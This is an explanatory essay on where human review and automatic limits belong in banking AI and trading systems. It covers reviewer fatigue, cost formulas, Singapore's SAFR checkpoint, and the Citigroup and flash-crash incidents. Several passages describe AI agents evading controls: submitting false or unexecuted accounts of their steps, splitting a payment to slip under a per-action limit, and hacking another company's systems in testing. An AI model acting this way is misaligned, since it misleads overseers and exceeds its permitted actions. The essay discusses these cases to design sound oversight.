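They propose changes to both the software and working conditions. An agent's interface could interrupt the analyst at a few important points to help her regain an overview of what the agent has done. For the importer's transfer, the software might require her to open the depositors' records before she can approve the agent's conclusion. If it required this for every harmless alert, she would probably start clicking through the request too, so the bank has to decide which cases justify the interruption. Employers could also train staff to recognise fatigue,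 rotate them between tasks and set aside time to maintain their skills.

Their paper is a position paper and reports no new experiment. The general problem is well known from older kinds of automation, and it probably affects bank analysts too. However, the evidence from coding does not show how often analysts miss an agent's mistakes, or how much the proposed changes would help. Supervision could be harder in a bank than in software development, because a developer can run code to find out whether it works, while an analyst may never learn whether the importer was laundering money.

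### When a lender's judgement helps

Other research in finance supports giving people some discretion. Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta let working lenders adjust a credit model's output in a field experiment, published in 2020 as *Machine + man*, and found that the lenders' judgement could improve on the model.

This is compatible with the less encouraging experiments if the lenders had information that the model lacked. Suppose the furniture importer applies for a loan after three months of falling deposits, which the model treats as a sign of trouble. The loan officer has visited the company and knows that a flood closed its warehouse, that the insurer has agreed to pay, and that customers are still placing orders. Raising the importer's rating for these reasons adds information to the decision, but raising it because the owner is charming adds only her own preference.

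When decisions are yes-or-no, a loan officer's overrides increase the number of right decisions only if the model was wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides. Suppose the model is right on 70 of 100 borderline applications and she overrides 20 of its decisions. If she picks the 20 at random, she corrects about 6 mistakes and creates about 14, so the number of right decisions falls from 70 to about 62. If her knowledge of the borrowers lets her pick 20 that include 15 of the model's mistakes, she corrects those 15 and creates 5, and the number rises to 80.

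A loan officer's incentives affect which ratings she overrides. If the bank pays her a commission on every loan, she gains from raising ratings and has little reason to lower them, even when she knows that a borrower is hiding a problem. If her pay depends partly on whether the loans are repaid, she has a reason to use what she knows to lower ratings as well as raise them. She also can't learn when to trust her own judgement unless she finds out how her earlier overrides turned out. Business lenders may have months to collect private information and eventually learn whether a borrower repaid, but an analyst with eight minutes to review a money-laundering alert may have neither advantage.

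The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had a financial incentive to choose well, but they had no private information and got no feedback between choices, so they had little chance to use discretion well. Amarasinghe and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own results. They suspect that the fraud model relied on the same signals as the analysts, so its score gave the analysts little new information. If so, the analysts also had little information to add to the score.

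Human reviewers are most useful when the model's prediction is uncertain and they can obtain evidence that would settle the case, for example by phoning the cardholder. Sending them the uncertain cases is not enough by itself, since the fraud analysts reviewed exactly those payments and still missed half of the fraud. Researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, consider human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. However, *Crediting humans*, a study of consumer lending, notes that empirical understanding is lacking of the real-world conditions that affect decisions shared between people and software.

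### Can an oversight requirement protect a flawed system?

Poor reviewers may do harm beyond missing mistakes. Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can make a flawed system seem legitimate. A public body may be able to use an algorithm that people would otherwise reject by promising that an official will check every decision. If the official cannot correct the algorithm, the promise reassures the public without making anyone safer. The body can also blame the official when a decision goes wrong.

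Green was writing about government, but credit scoring is a close parallel. SCHUFA, a German company, supplies banks with scores that estimate whether a customer will repay. A bank employee formally made each lending decision, so the process appeared to include human judgement. According to Barot, employees systematically relied on the score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union found that their involvement was not meaningful and treated the score itself as an automated decision.

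The case supports Green's concern that a reviewer can be present and change nothing. It also shows that oversight in name only does not always protect a system in court, because the court examined what the employees actually did. But that required a lawsuit, and most borrowers who are refused will not bring one.

Green's critics reply that firms should design oversight better instead of giving up on it. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the full report on the experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, recommends giving reviewers guidelines on when to override a model, a way to record their reasons, and data on their own performance and biases. Most importantly, it recommends that organisations monitor the combined results of the person and the model, because testing the model alone would not reveal a bias that people add later.

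*Better together* defends human oversight on wider grounds, connecting it with fairness, in the sense of accountability and empathy, and with preventing bias. Experiments that count right and wrong decisions do not measure these benefits. If the bank wrongly freezes the importer's account, the owner may value being able to explain the deposits to someone who can release the money, even if that person is no better than the model at recognising criminals on average.

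This reply is persuasive about what oversight could achieve, but the evidence that the improvements work is weak. Gaudeul and colleagues based their recommendations on the experiment's results and on interviews and workshops, and did not test whether guidelines and feedback made reviewers discriminate less. When researchers compared explanations for fraud analysts with random ones, the results also cast doubt on an improvement that had seemed sensible.

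Green proposes that before an organisation uses an algorithm, it should justify doing so and provide evidence that people can carry out the oversight it promises. This seems a better starting point for a bank than assuming that reviewers are either effective or useless. The bank would keep the loan officer who knows about the flooded warehouse, and it could keep the fraud analysts too, since they probably save money. But it would have to plan for about half of the fraud in their queue to get through.

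## Which decisions should wait for a person?

To decide which cases should wait for a reviewer, a bank can compare what a review is likely to save with what it costs. Even a reviewer who misses half of the system's mistakes can save the bank money if those mistakes are expensive. If mistakes are rare and cheap, review can cost more than it saves, even when the reviewer is much more accurate.

### Comparing the expected costs

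Review pays when:

p × c × L > R + D + W

On the left, p is the chance that the system is wrong, c is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong decision, and L is the loss that the correction avoids. On the right, R is the cost of her time and D is the cost of making customers wait. W is the expected cost of wrong overrides, in which she replaces a right decision with a wrong one.

Suppose the system is wrong in 2% of cases and each mistake costs the bank €5,000. A reviewer who corrects half of the mistakes and never overrides a right decision saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × €5,000 = €50 per review. If review and delay together cost €25, the bank gains €25 per review. If the reviewer is tired and corrects only 10% of the mistakes, the average saving falls to €10 and the bank loses €15 per review. To break even, she has to correct a quarter of the mistakes.

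Wrong overrides can also change whether review is worthwhile. The system is right in the other 98% of cases. If the reviewer overturns 1% of those decisions, at a cost of €1,000 each, W is about €10 and the gain shrinks to €15. If she overturns 4% of them, W is about €39 and the review loses money, even though she still corrects half of the system's mistakes.

If 15 of 100 payments are fraudulent, fraud analysts who see the risk score would stop about 7 of the frauds and turn away about 10 honest shoppers, at the rates Amarasinghe and colleagues measured. Not counting wages, this is better than approving every payment only if a fraud costs the retailer at least 1.4 times as much as a wrongly declined payment.

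The bank should use the error rate for the kind of case being decided rather than the average across all cases. Suppose 1,000 cases contain 20 mistakes, the same 2% as before, but the system is wrong in 0.5% of 900 routine cases and 15.5% of 100 unusual ones. Reviewing all 1,000 avoids €50,000 of losses and costs €25,000. Reviewing only the unusual ones avoids €38,750 and costs €2,500, so the net gain rises from €25,000 to €36,250. But the bank has to know which cases are unusual. A model that gives a high confidence score to a wrong decision about the furniture importer's transfer would put that transfer among the 900 routine cases.

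When reviewers have no spare time, every case they open delays another, so an hour of their work costs the bank more than an hour's wages. Four 10-minute reviews that save €60 each should therefore come before one 40-minute review that saves €100, because together they save €240 in the same time.

### Losses that are easy to undercount

L should include only the loss that waiting can prevent. If a thief buys a €5,000 watch with a stolen card and the bank can usually recover €4,000 through a dispute, holding the purchase protects only the other €1,000. With the same error and correction rates, a review would save €10 and cost €25. An instant transfer of €5,000 that nobody can recover justifies the review. A bank should also leave a margin for irreversible actions, because it cannot repair the damage if it later finds that it underestimated the error rate.

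A bank may also leave out losses that fall on someone else. If it wrongly closes the importer's account, it might lose €300 a year in fees, while the importer cannot pay its staff. A bank that counted only its own loss would close the account without a review. Contracts can also shift losses to customers. Some US banks are changing their user agreements to hold customers responsible for what their AI agents do, according to The Business Times' *AI agents not something to be 'let loose' on customers' life savings*. This reduces the bank's L, and so its reason to review an agent's payments, without making the customer any safer.

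Even a calculation that includes the customer's loss can justify a wrong refusal if other people save enough. Many people would object that someone who loses an account or a loan deserves a hearing, whatever the average outcome. In some places the law gives customers that right, and the bank must then provide a hearing even if it costs more than it saves.

Rare, very large losses are hard to put into the formula because nobody has enough experience to estimate p. Suppose a faulty software release could cost a trading firm €400 million, and a second technician would notice the fault half the time. If the chance of such a fault is 1 in 1,000, the second check is worth €200,000. If it is 1 in 100,000, the check is still worth €2,000 and takes perhaps an hour. The firm should therefore not wait for a better estimate before requiring the check, which Knight Capital lacked when its technician missed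 a server.

An average also treats a single loss of €400 million as equal to 1,000 losses of €400,000. A firm could survive the smaller losses if they came over several years, but the single loss might bankrupt it.

### Choosing which analyst gets which case

A bank with too few reviewers often sends them the cases on which the model is least certain. This helps only if the reviewers do better than the model on those cases. Methods called learning to defer use past decisions to estimate where a person is likely to be right and the model wrong, and send those cases to a reviewer.

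Most of the early methods ignored workload. If one analyst is better than her colleagues at everything, they would send her every case, as *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out. Ideally she would decide only the hardest cases, where her colleagues are most likely to make mistakes. In this invented example, each of two analysts has time for one alert:

| Expected cost of mistakes | Senior analyst | Junior analyst |
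|---|---|---|
| Transfer by a four-month-old company | €100 | €400 |
| Card purchase near the customer's home | €20 | €50 |

The senior analyst is better at reviewing both kinds of alert. The bank's expected loss is €150 if she takes the transfer and her colleague takes the purchase, but €420 if they swap. If the bank assigned alerts in order of arrival, it would get the worse result whenever the purchase came in first and went to the senior analyst.

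*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) presents DeCCaF, a method that assigns whole batches of fraud alerts in this way. A screening model, trained on three months of data and checked on the fourth, first raises the alerts. DeCCaF then divides them among the analysts, taking into account the cost of each kind of mistake and the number of alerts each analyst can handle. Because fraud is rare, the researchers judge the results by cost rather than accuracy.

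A bank that wants to use such a method needs to know how its analysts decide different kinds of cases. Collecting enough of their decisions is expensive, and no suitable fraud data was public. *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) therefore introduced a synthetic dataset of bank account fraud with the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts, who have different biases and rely on different features. The paper uses the dataset to compare methods in 300 scenarios. DeCCaF was also tested on synthetic analysts, whose chance of a mistake varies with the case.

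These tests measure how well a method finds patterns that the researchers built into their simulated analysts. They are useful for choosing between methods, but a bank can't use them to predict how much it would save, because real analysts get tired, learn from each other and change their decisions when they see a score.

Real records also suffer from the selective labels problem, because the bank often never learns whether a payment an analyst declined was fraudulent. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* argues that learning to defer cannot handle this, because its methods need the right answers to judge people's decisions. Suppose one analyst declines nearly everything. Her only visible mistakes are the frauds she approves, and she approves almost nothing. A system that learned from visible mistakes would rate her the best analyst on the team and send her more cases. The bank could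 correct this by letting through a small random sample of the payments she declined, but it would have to bear the losses from any fraud among them.

All of this work also treats a case as a single decision to approve or decline. An AI agent makes dozens of smaller choices before that decision, so a bank also has to decide at which of them a person should step in.

### Approving actions, approving rules, or hearing complaints

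A person can approve each of the agent's actions, approve in advance the rules for a whole class of actions, review a finished case, or hear a complaint from the customer. Each choice lets her prevent different mistakes.

| What the person does | What she can prevent | What she will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | A wrong payment, before the money leaves | Patterns that appear only across many cases |
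| Approves the rule | A bad rule, before it affects anyone | Honest customers whom a sensible rule happens to catch |
| Reviews afterwards | The same mistake in later cases | Harm that nobody can reverse |
| Hears appeals | Further harm to a customer who complains | Criminals whom the system cleared, and customers who never complain |

In the Financial Stability Board's case study of an agent that drafts fraud rules, the bank's staff approve the rules rather than individual payments, which saves time. For example, if a proposed rule would stop 2,000 payments a month, an analyst might spend four hours testing it on old payments. Reviewing each stopped payment instead, at 9.6 minutes each, would take 320 hours every month.

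A wrong approval also does more harm, because a bad rule affects every payment that matches it. Suppose one in 20 proposed rules is bad, and each bad rule blocks 1,500 honest payments, at a cost of €20 per payment, before someone withdraws it. An analyst who catches half of the bad rules saves an average of €750 per proposed rule, which is a good return on four hours' work. She may still miss the combined effect of several rules. If ten rules each block a different 0.2% of honest payments, each looks harmless in its own test, but together they block 2%.

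The agent can also propose more rules than the fraud team can test. If it proposed 40 a day and each took four hours to test, the team would need 20 analysts. If the team spent only ten minutes on each rule, it would approve rules with little scrutiny, much as tired analysts approve alerts.

Rules are easier to approve than an agent's instructions. An analyst can work out exactly which payments the rule "above €10,000 to a payee less than a week old" will match. If the instruction is "close alerts that have an innocent explanation", she can't tell which explanations the agent will accept. She can try the agent on old alerts, but her approval may be out of date after the next change to its model or tools.

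Reviewing decisions afterwards works well when the bank can still undo them. It delays nobody, and the reviewer can compare 50 closed alerts. She might then notice that the agent never looks up depositors, which an analyst approving one case at a time could easily overlook.

Appeals bring in evidence that the bank didn't have, such as the importer's invoices for six sofas. The system's mistakes also tend to be more common among appealed cases, since an honest customer has more reason to complain than a thief. If the system is wrong in 2% of all cases but in 30% of those that customers appeal, an hour reviewing appeals will correct far more mistakes than an hour reviewing cases picked at random.

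Appeals are a poor way to count mistakes, though. If a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 customers, 100 appeal and 80 win, the bank knows of only 80 mistakes. The other 900 may not have known that they could appeal, or may have gone to another bank. Some cannot appeal effectively because the bank is not allowed to tell them about a money-laundering report. Mistakes in the customer's favour never lead to an appeal, so a bank that relied on appeals alone would not learn about the crime it misses.

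The person who hears the appeal also needs to review the evidence from scratch. If she opens the same file with the same score and summary at the top, she may repeat the original mistake, and the customer will believe two people have examined the case.

### Singapore's check before an agent acts

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper that sets out a procedure for making this choice for AI agents. MAS wrote it with financial institutions and technology companies. The framework is called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), where "runtime" means while the agent is working. According to Fintech News Singapore, it covers agents that might make payments, submit trading orders, approve credit or settle insurance claims.

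SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. The law firm summary Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes its parts. Suppose the bank's agent has investigated the importer's €48,000 transfer and wants to release it:

1. The agent submits a structured record, the "governance envelope", of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence.
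2. The checkpoint verifies the agent's identity against a register. If the bank has not registered the agent, the process stops here.
3. The checkpoint retrieves the rules that apply to the action from a "controls repository". These can come from the law, the bank's own policies, the terms of a product or the customer's instructions.
4. A "disposition engine" checks the proposed release against those rules and chooses one of four outcomes.
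5. An audit log records the decision in a form that nobody can alter without leaving traces.

The outcomes are below, with invented examples from a bank that lets its agent release payments of up to €5,000:

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | The action does not go ahead | The agent tries to pay a firm on a sanctions list |
| Escalate | A person decides | The agent wants to release the importer's €48,000 |
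| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead at once | The agent releases a €40 purchase that the cardholder has confirmed |
| Observe | The action goes ahead, with a flag for monitoring | The agent releases a €900 transfer of a kind it has rarely seen |

*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that firms can use to set the boundaries between these outcomes: reversibility, financial materiality, the severity of the effect on the customer, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty. These match much of the expected-cost rule, since the size of the payment, the effect on the customer and the chance of reversing it all bear on L, and novelty is a rough guide to p. None of the five concerns the reviewer, so a bank could apply them carefully and still escalate more cases than its staff have time to read. It also needs to consider the reviewer's workload and chance of correcting a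 mistake.

The white paper criticises firms for escalating cases to analysts through "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no record for auditors. Knight Capital's 97 unread emails are an extreme example. Under SAFR, an escalation would come with the agent's envelope, giving the analyst the agent's proposal and evidence in a consistent format.

The agent writes that envelope itself, which is a weakness. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that an attacker could manipulate an agent into submitting a false but internally consistent account of its steps. An ordinary mistake could also make the account false, for instance if the envelope lists a search for the six depositors that the agent planned but never ran. Boksic recommends comparing the envelope with a separate record of the agent's requests to other systems. The advice is sound, although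 his company, Treblle, sells software that makes such records.

How a firm installs the checkpoint may matter here. In what Fintech News Singapore calls native integration, the agent produces a governance record before each action. In the gateway model, separate software intercepts the requests that an existing agent sends. A gateway can record those requests, which should make it easier to tell when a search never happened.

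A check on single actions can also miss what they add up to. If the bank lets an agent send up to €2,500 without approval, the agent could send the supplier the whole €48,000 in 20 payments of €2,400, and each would pass. The rules in the repository therefore have to cover totals as well as single payments.

SAFR is not regulatory guidance. Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, notes that it does not set out what supervisors expect of firms now or may expect later. A bank in Singapore can therefore ignore it, adopt parts of it or build something different. Even adopting it might not satisfy supervisors. Bryan Keasberry of Fenergo, which sells compliance software, says in The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work* that firms will have to show that such controls work and that people are genuinely accountable for them.

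Firms have tried the framework in payments and treasury operations, wealth management and client work, and the white paper gives examples from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC with Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. The summaries by Fintech News Singapore and Rajah & Tann Asia describe what the firms used SAFR for, but give no error rates, delays or numbers of escalated cases. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, spoke about the lessons of the first phase in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* reports these lessons as principles, such as giving agents enough autonomy to be useful within clear boundaries, and includes no measurements. The most useful number would be the share of escalated actions that a person changed. A share close to zero would mean either that the agents were nearly always right or that the reviewers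 were approving whatever they saw.

More evidence may follow. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS has released an open-source version of SAFR for firms to experiment with. MAS is also planning a sandbox (a controlled setting for trials) in which agents will manage companies' cash and make payments. In the cash-management trials, the company will set the agent's mandate and the bank will set the controls, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*.

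Those agents will act for customers, not the bank, and Chia observed that a bank may not know whether an agent has the customer's full authority or is following its instructions. MAS wants to develop a "know your agent" protocol that would let the bank see whom an agent represents and what it is allowed to do. If the importer's own agent ordered the €48,000 transfer, the bank's analyst might phone the owner and find that he had never heard of the supplier, because he had only told the agent to buy fabric.

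### Should regulators require more approvals?

Financial firms and their advisers mostly support limits on agents but object to approving each action. Ravi Menon, who used to lead MAS and now chairs the Global Finance & Technology Network, compared agents to portfolio managers at an HSBC conference in November 2026. He said a family that hires a portfolio manager sets limits but does not approve every trade, and he saw no reason to give an agent looser limits (The Business Times, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, 2026).

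The strongest practical argument for his approach is that attention is limited. Suppose a rule required 20 analysts to approve all 10,000 actions that a bank's agents propose each day. Working eight hours each, they would have 58 seconds per action. If they had to approve only the 500 riskiest, they would have 19 minutes for each. Requiring approval for every action could therefore make the important reviews worse, and the bank could still truthfully tell customers that a person had approved everything. Instant payments leave no time for an analyst's approval.

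These arguments also suit the firms that make them. HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa were among the eight industry members that worked on the SAFR white paper, and all of them would save money if fewer actions had to wait for a person. That is a reason to ask for evidence that the limits work, even if the arithmetic is right, and the published accounts of SAFR contain little of it.

Menon's comparison with a portfolio manager is also less favourable to the industry than it first appears, because clients can examine a manager's reputation, licence and record before they stop watching each trade. Menon himself argued that an agent should earn autonomy step by step, and that nobody should give it standing access to anything where it could do damage it cannot undo.

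People who want closer control argue that checks made before an agent starts work cannot anticipate what it will do. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion platform, applies this argument to the EU's rules on human oversight. It argues that firms must show oversight of each action, not only of the model, because an agent that passed every test can still cause a loss through a series of steps that each look harmless. Overseeing each action does not necessarily require a person to approve it, and an automatic checkpoint like SAFR's might satisfy much of the demand. IMDA, Singapore's media and telecommunications regulator, likewise wants meaningful human control throughout the life of agents that can change records or make payments.

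UOB, a Singapore bank, has about 30 internal agents that help staff with customer checks, money-laundering screening and fraud detection. Its chief financial officer, Leong Yung Chee, told The Business Times that he was comfortable with agents that assist employees. But he said the protections for payments by customers' own agents were not yet mature, and he wanted more care before such an agent could authorise a payment by itself.

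Unlike a firm's own calculation, a duty to have a person approve decisions makes the firm protect people whose losses it does not bear, such as the importer whose account it closes. Without that duty, competition can push banks to drop reviews that their customers would have wanted. But approval by a person would not solve every problem with agents, because an agent that gets around its controls does not stop to ask for approval. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into another company's systems during testing.

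The Financial Stability Board's June draft lets firms choose which decisions should wait for a person. It recommends matching human oversight to a system's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability, and describes its practices as a menu, not an international standard. This flexibility avoids wasting reviewers' time on trivial actions, but a bank that wants fewer reviews can describe its own system as low-risk.

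Menon's idea of earned autonomy can make that judgement more objective, because a bank can calculate how long a record it needs. If each mistake loses €5,000, reviewers correct half of the mistakes and each review costs €25, then review costs more than it saves when the agent is wrong in less than 1% of cases. If analysts check 300 of the agent's actions and find no mistakes, the bank can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. This assumes that the analysts notice every mistake. If they notice only half, the bank needs about 600 cases in which they find none. It also has to start counting again when the agent gets a new model or new tools.

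An agent that closes small alerts could build such a record within days. For decisions that could each lose €500,000, the same calculation requires an error rate below 0.01%, which would take about 30,000 clean cases to show, even if analysts noticed every error. Few banks make that many decisions of this size before the agent changes, so a person should keep approving these decisions wherever there is time.

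## Which limits and stops work without waiting for a person?

When there is no time to approve a decision, people can still control it by deciding in advance what the system may not do. A risk manager might spend a week choosing the largest order that a trading desk may send. Software then applies that limit to every order without waiting for the manager.

An order limit caps a single action, such as one trade or one payment. An exposure limit caps a running total, such as all the shares a desk holds or all the loans an automated lender approves in a day. Either can be a hard limit, which the user cannot click past, or a soft warning, which the user can dismiss. Other controls stop a whole system, pause a market, hold a payment or take away some of an agent's permissions. The details vary, but typical arrangements look like this:

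| Control | Who sets it | What triggers it | What it stops | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | The firm's risk managers | An order or total above a set size | The order, before it leaves | Staff must correct the order, or risk managers must change the limit |
| Soft warning | The firm's risk managers | The same, usually at a lower level | Nothing, unless the user cancels | The user, with a click |
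| Kill switch | The firm, and sometimes the exchange | A person's command or a preset loss | Everything one system does | A senior person outside the team that runs the system |
| Market pause | The exchange or its regulator | A price move beyond a preset range | Trading by everyone in a contract or share | The exchange, usually after a fixed time |
| Payment hold | The bank, within the law | A suspicion of fraud | One payment | Bank staff, before a legal deadline |
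| Reduced permissions | The manager responsible for the agent | Mistakes or unusual behaviour | Some of the agent's actions | A person who has reviewed the cause |

Exposure limits are harder to enforce than order limits, because the total can change during the check. Suppose an automated lender is allowed to approve up to €10 million a day and has already approved €9.9 million. If two copies of the software read that total at the same moment, each can approve an €80,000 loan, and the total becomes €10.06 million. To prevent this, the software has to reserve the loan amount against the limit before it approves the loan.

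### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Two UK regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms and markets behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees the safety of large firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give almost the same account.

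A client's trade had left Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices, and the trader wanted to hedge, or offset, part of that risk by selling a basket of shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units, each worth $7,684.40, instead of the field for dollars. The trader then checked the value in only one field. That field's price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected number. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

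At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override every soft warning with one click, and overrode them. A final window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | What stopped there | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
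| Basket as entered | – | $444 billion |
| Hard limits on single orders | 58 orders, $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Soft warnings and final confirmation | Nothing | $196 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets | 7 orders, $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | 242 orders, $163 billion | $24.6 billion |

The automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the basket, but the remainder was more than 400 times the size of the intended sale. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 9:07 and cancelled the order at 9:10:30, after several attempts. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

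Citigroup's orders were live for almost 14 minutes, and it took about ten minutes for anyone to notice the problem. The loss could have been far larger if the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the day. When the trader cancelled, the algorithm had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received. At Knight Capital, staff noticed the problem quickly but could not find the cause.

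The people monitoring trading did not help. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about very large orders but escalated none. While the market fell, its staff phoned other desks and read the news to find out why. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later.

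The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024).

### Why the limits let so much through

Citigroup's main hard limit allowed up to $2 billion for each order in a basket. A basket of 349 orders could therefore reach $698 billion without breaking it. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled all the orders. Citigroup added a basket limit 11 days after the incident and cut the limit on single orders to $250 million.

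A $4 billion limit would still allow a basket 69 times as large as the trader intended. The limit has to allow the desk's largest genuine trades, so it can prevent a disaster but not an ordinary mistake. Catching smaller mistakes requires a lower limit that a person can override for a good reason. Citigroup had a soft limit of $100 million on whole baskets, a sensible level for a $58 million trade. But this limit relied on the same missing price data, so the system displayed a warning that the total could not be found. The trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to read the warning.

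If a hard limit cannot calculate a total, it should block the order. This is safer, but every failure of the price feed would then stop legitimate trades too. A second price source would reduce that problem, and the previous day's closing price would have been accurate enough to catch a $444 billion basket.

Another control, which suspended an order if the share's price moved too far after the order arrived, had become too loose. Citigroup raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and did not review it again until after the incident. A temporary change to a limit should therefore have an end date, so that the old setting returns unless someone decides otherwise.

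The incident shows that the firm should not rely on a warning where a mistake could cost it tens of millions. The final window gave one total, $196 billion, and the trader still clicked "OK", although one incident cannot establish how often traders ignore a clear warning. Better warnings would still help, since nobody can be expected to read 711 lines while placing a trade.

The covering desk could also resume orders that the price control had suspended. Neither regulator reports that the desk did so, but its staff did not know that the orders were a mistake. A person should have to find out why an order was suspended before resuming it.

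### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

An exchange can pause trading for everyone, which no single firm can do. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about 36 minutes. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down about 9%.

Some of the heaviest selling on May 6, 2010 was in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., one fund manager's automated program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, out of a planned 75,000. Mother Jones (2010) quotes these figures from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by the SEC and the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

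At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had designed the pause for moments when pending orders could set off a run of trades at extreme prices. Traders could still add, change or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then rose.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with bringing back buyers and leading to the recovery. The company had an interest in saying so, but in SEC (2010) slides, the rebound also dates from the pause. According to the trade body FIA, CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal afterwards.

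This is good evidence of when the recovery began but weaker evidence that the pause caused it. The exchange pauses trading only when prices are moving sharply, and some of those moves would reverse anyway as buyers looked for bargains. We can't observe what prices would have done that afternoon without the pause.

The pause did not stop the program either. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising. If the pause helped, it probably did so by giving buyers time to return. In five seconds, a trader can cancel an order or software can send a new one, but a person can rarely work out why a market is falling. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but could be too short after major news.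 A longer pause would give people more time to think but would also trap investors who need to sell or hedge.

The pause covered only the futures contract, and trading in individual shares broke down at about the same time. The market had circuit breakers to halt all share trading after a very large fall, but none triggered that day, according to Benzinga's *SEC Report*. The SEC then worked with the exchanges on pausing trading in any share whose price moved beyond a set limit. Citigroup, by contrast, had hard limits on single orders but none on the total.

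### Holding a payment for up to four business days

Banks in the UK can buy much more time to investigate a suspected scam. They previously had to get most payments to the recipient's account by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains the conditions:

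- The payment must be in pounds, take place wholly within the UK and not start with the recipient, so card purchases do not qualify.
- The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.
- It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day.
- It may use the delay only to contact the payer or others, such as the police or the recipient's bank, and decide whether to make the payment.

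If a customer orders a payment on a Thursday, the bank has until the end of Friday to find grounds for suspicion. If it finds them, it can hold the money until the following Wednesday. If the bank reaches the customer on Friday and the payment proves genuine, it must release the money at once. It must also tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it by the end of Friday, unless the law forbids this or the bank now suspects the customer.

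The furniture importer's €48,000 transfer would not qualify because it is in euros, it goes abroad, and the bank suspects the payer. But if the six depositors were scam victims paying in pounds between UK accounts, their own banks could have held the money before it reached the importer.

Software can act first when a payment looks unusual. The FCA expects banks to take account of their fraud-detection tools when they assess suspicion, but an unusual payment is only a reason to look further. Staff can then phone the customer, which is an advantage over a refusal by software alone. A customer who trusts the scammer may send the money through another bank, so staff may need time to persuade the customer as well as collect facts.

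The guidance does not show how much fraud this prevents. In November 2024, the FCA planned to collect data from firms before proposing a permanent way to monitor the rule. It expects banks to record the length of each delay, the grounds for suspicion, and whether the payment went through. These records could show how many honest customers had to wait.

Whether a hold is worthwhile depends heavily on the share of held payments that are scams. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 payments of £2,000, of which 150 are scams, and staff persuade half of the victims to stop. This saves customers £150,000, so the holds are worthwhile if the delay costs each of the 850 honest customers less than about £176. If only 20 of the payments are scams, that figure falls to about £20.

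Honest customers bear some of this cost. If a credit card payment arrives late, the bank must cover the resulting interest and charges, but it does not have to compensate a customer who misses an investment. Some firms also worried that when shoppers pay a merchant directly from their bank accounts, the merchant may assume the payment has failed and cancel the order, then receive the money days later.

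### What a kill switch leaves behind

A kill switch does not remove the risks that a faulty system has already taken on. In the Citigroup case, the trader expected the client's trade to leave the firm with a $1.075 billion position that gained or lost value with share prices. A kill switch that stopped all of the desk's trading would have ended the mistaken sales, but it would also have ended the hedging. Every 1% fall in the position's value would have cost Citigroup about $10.8 million.

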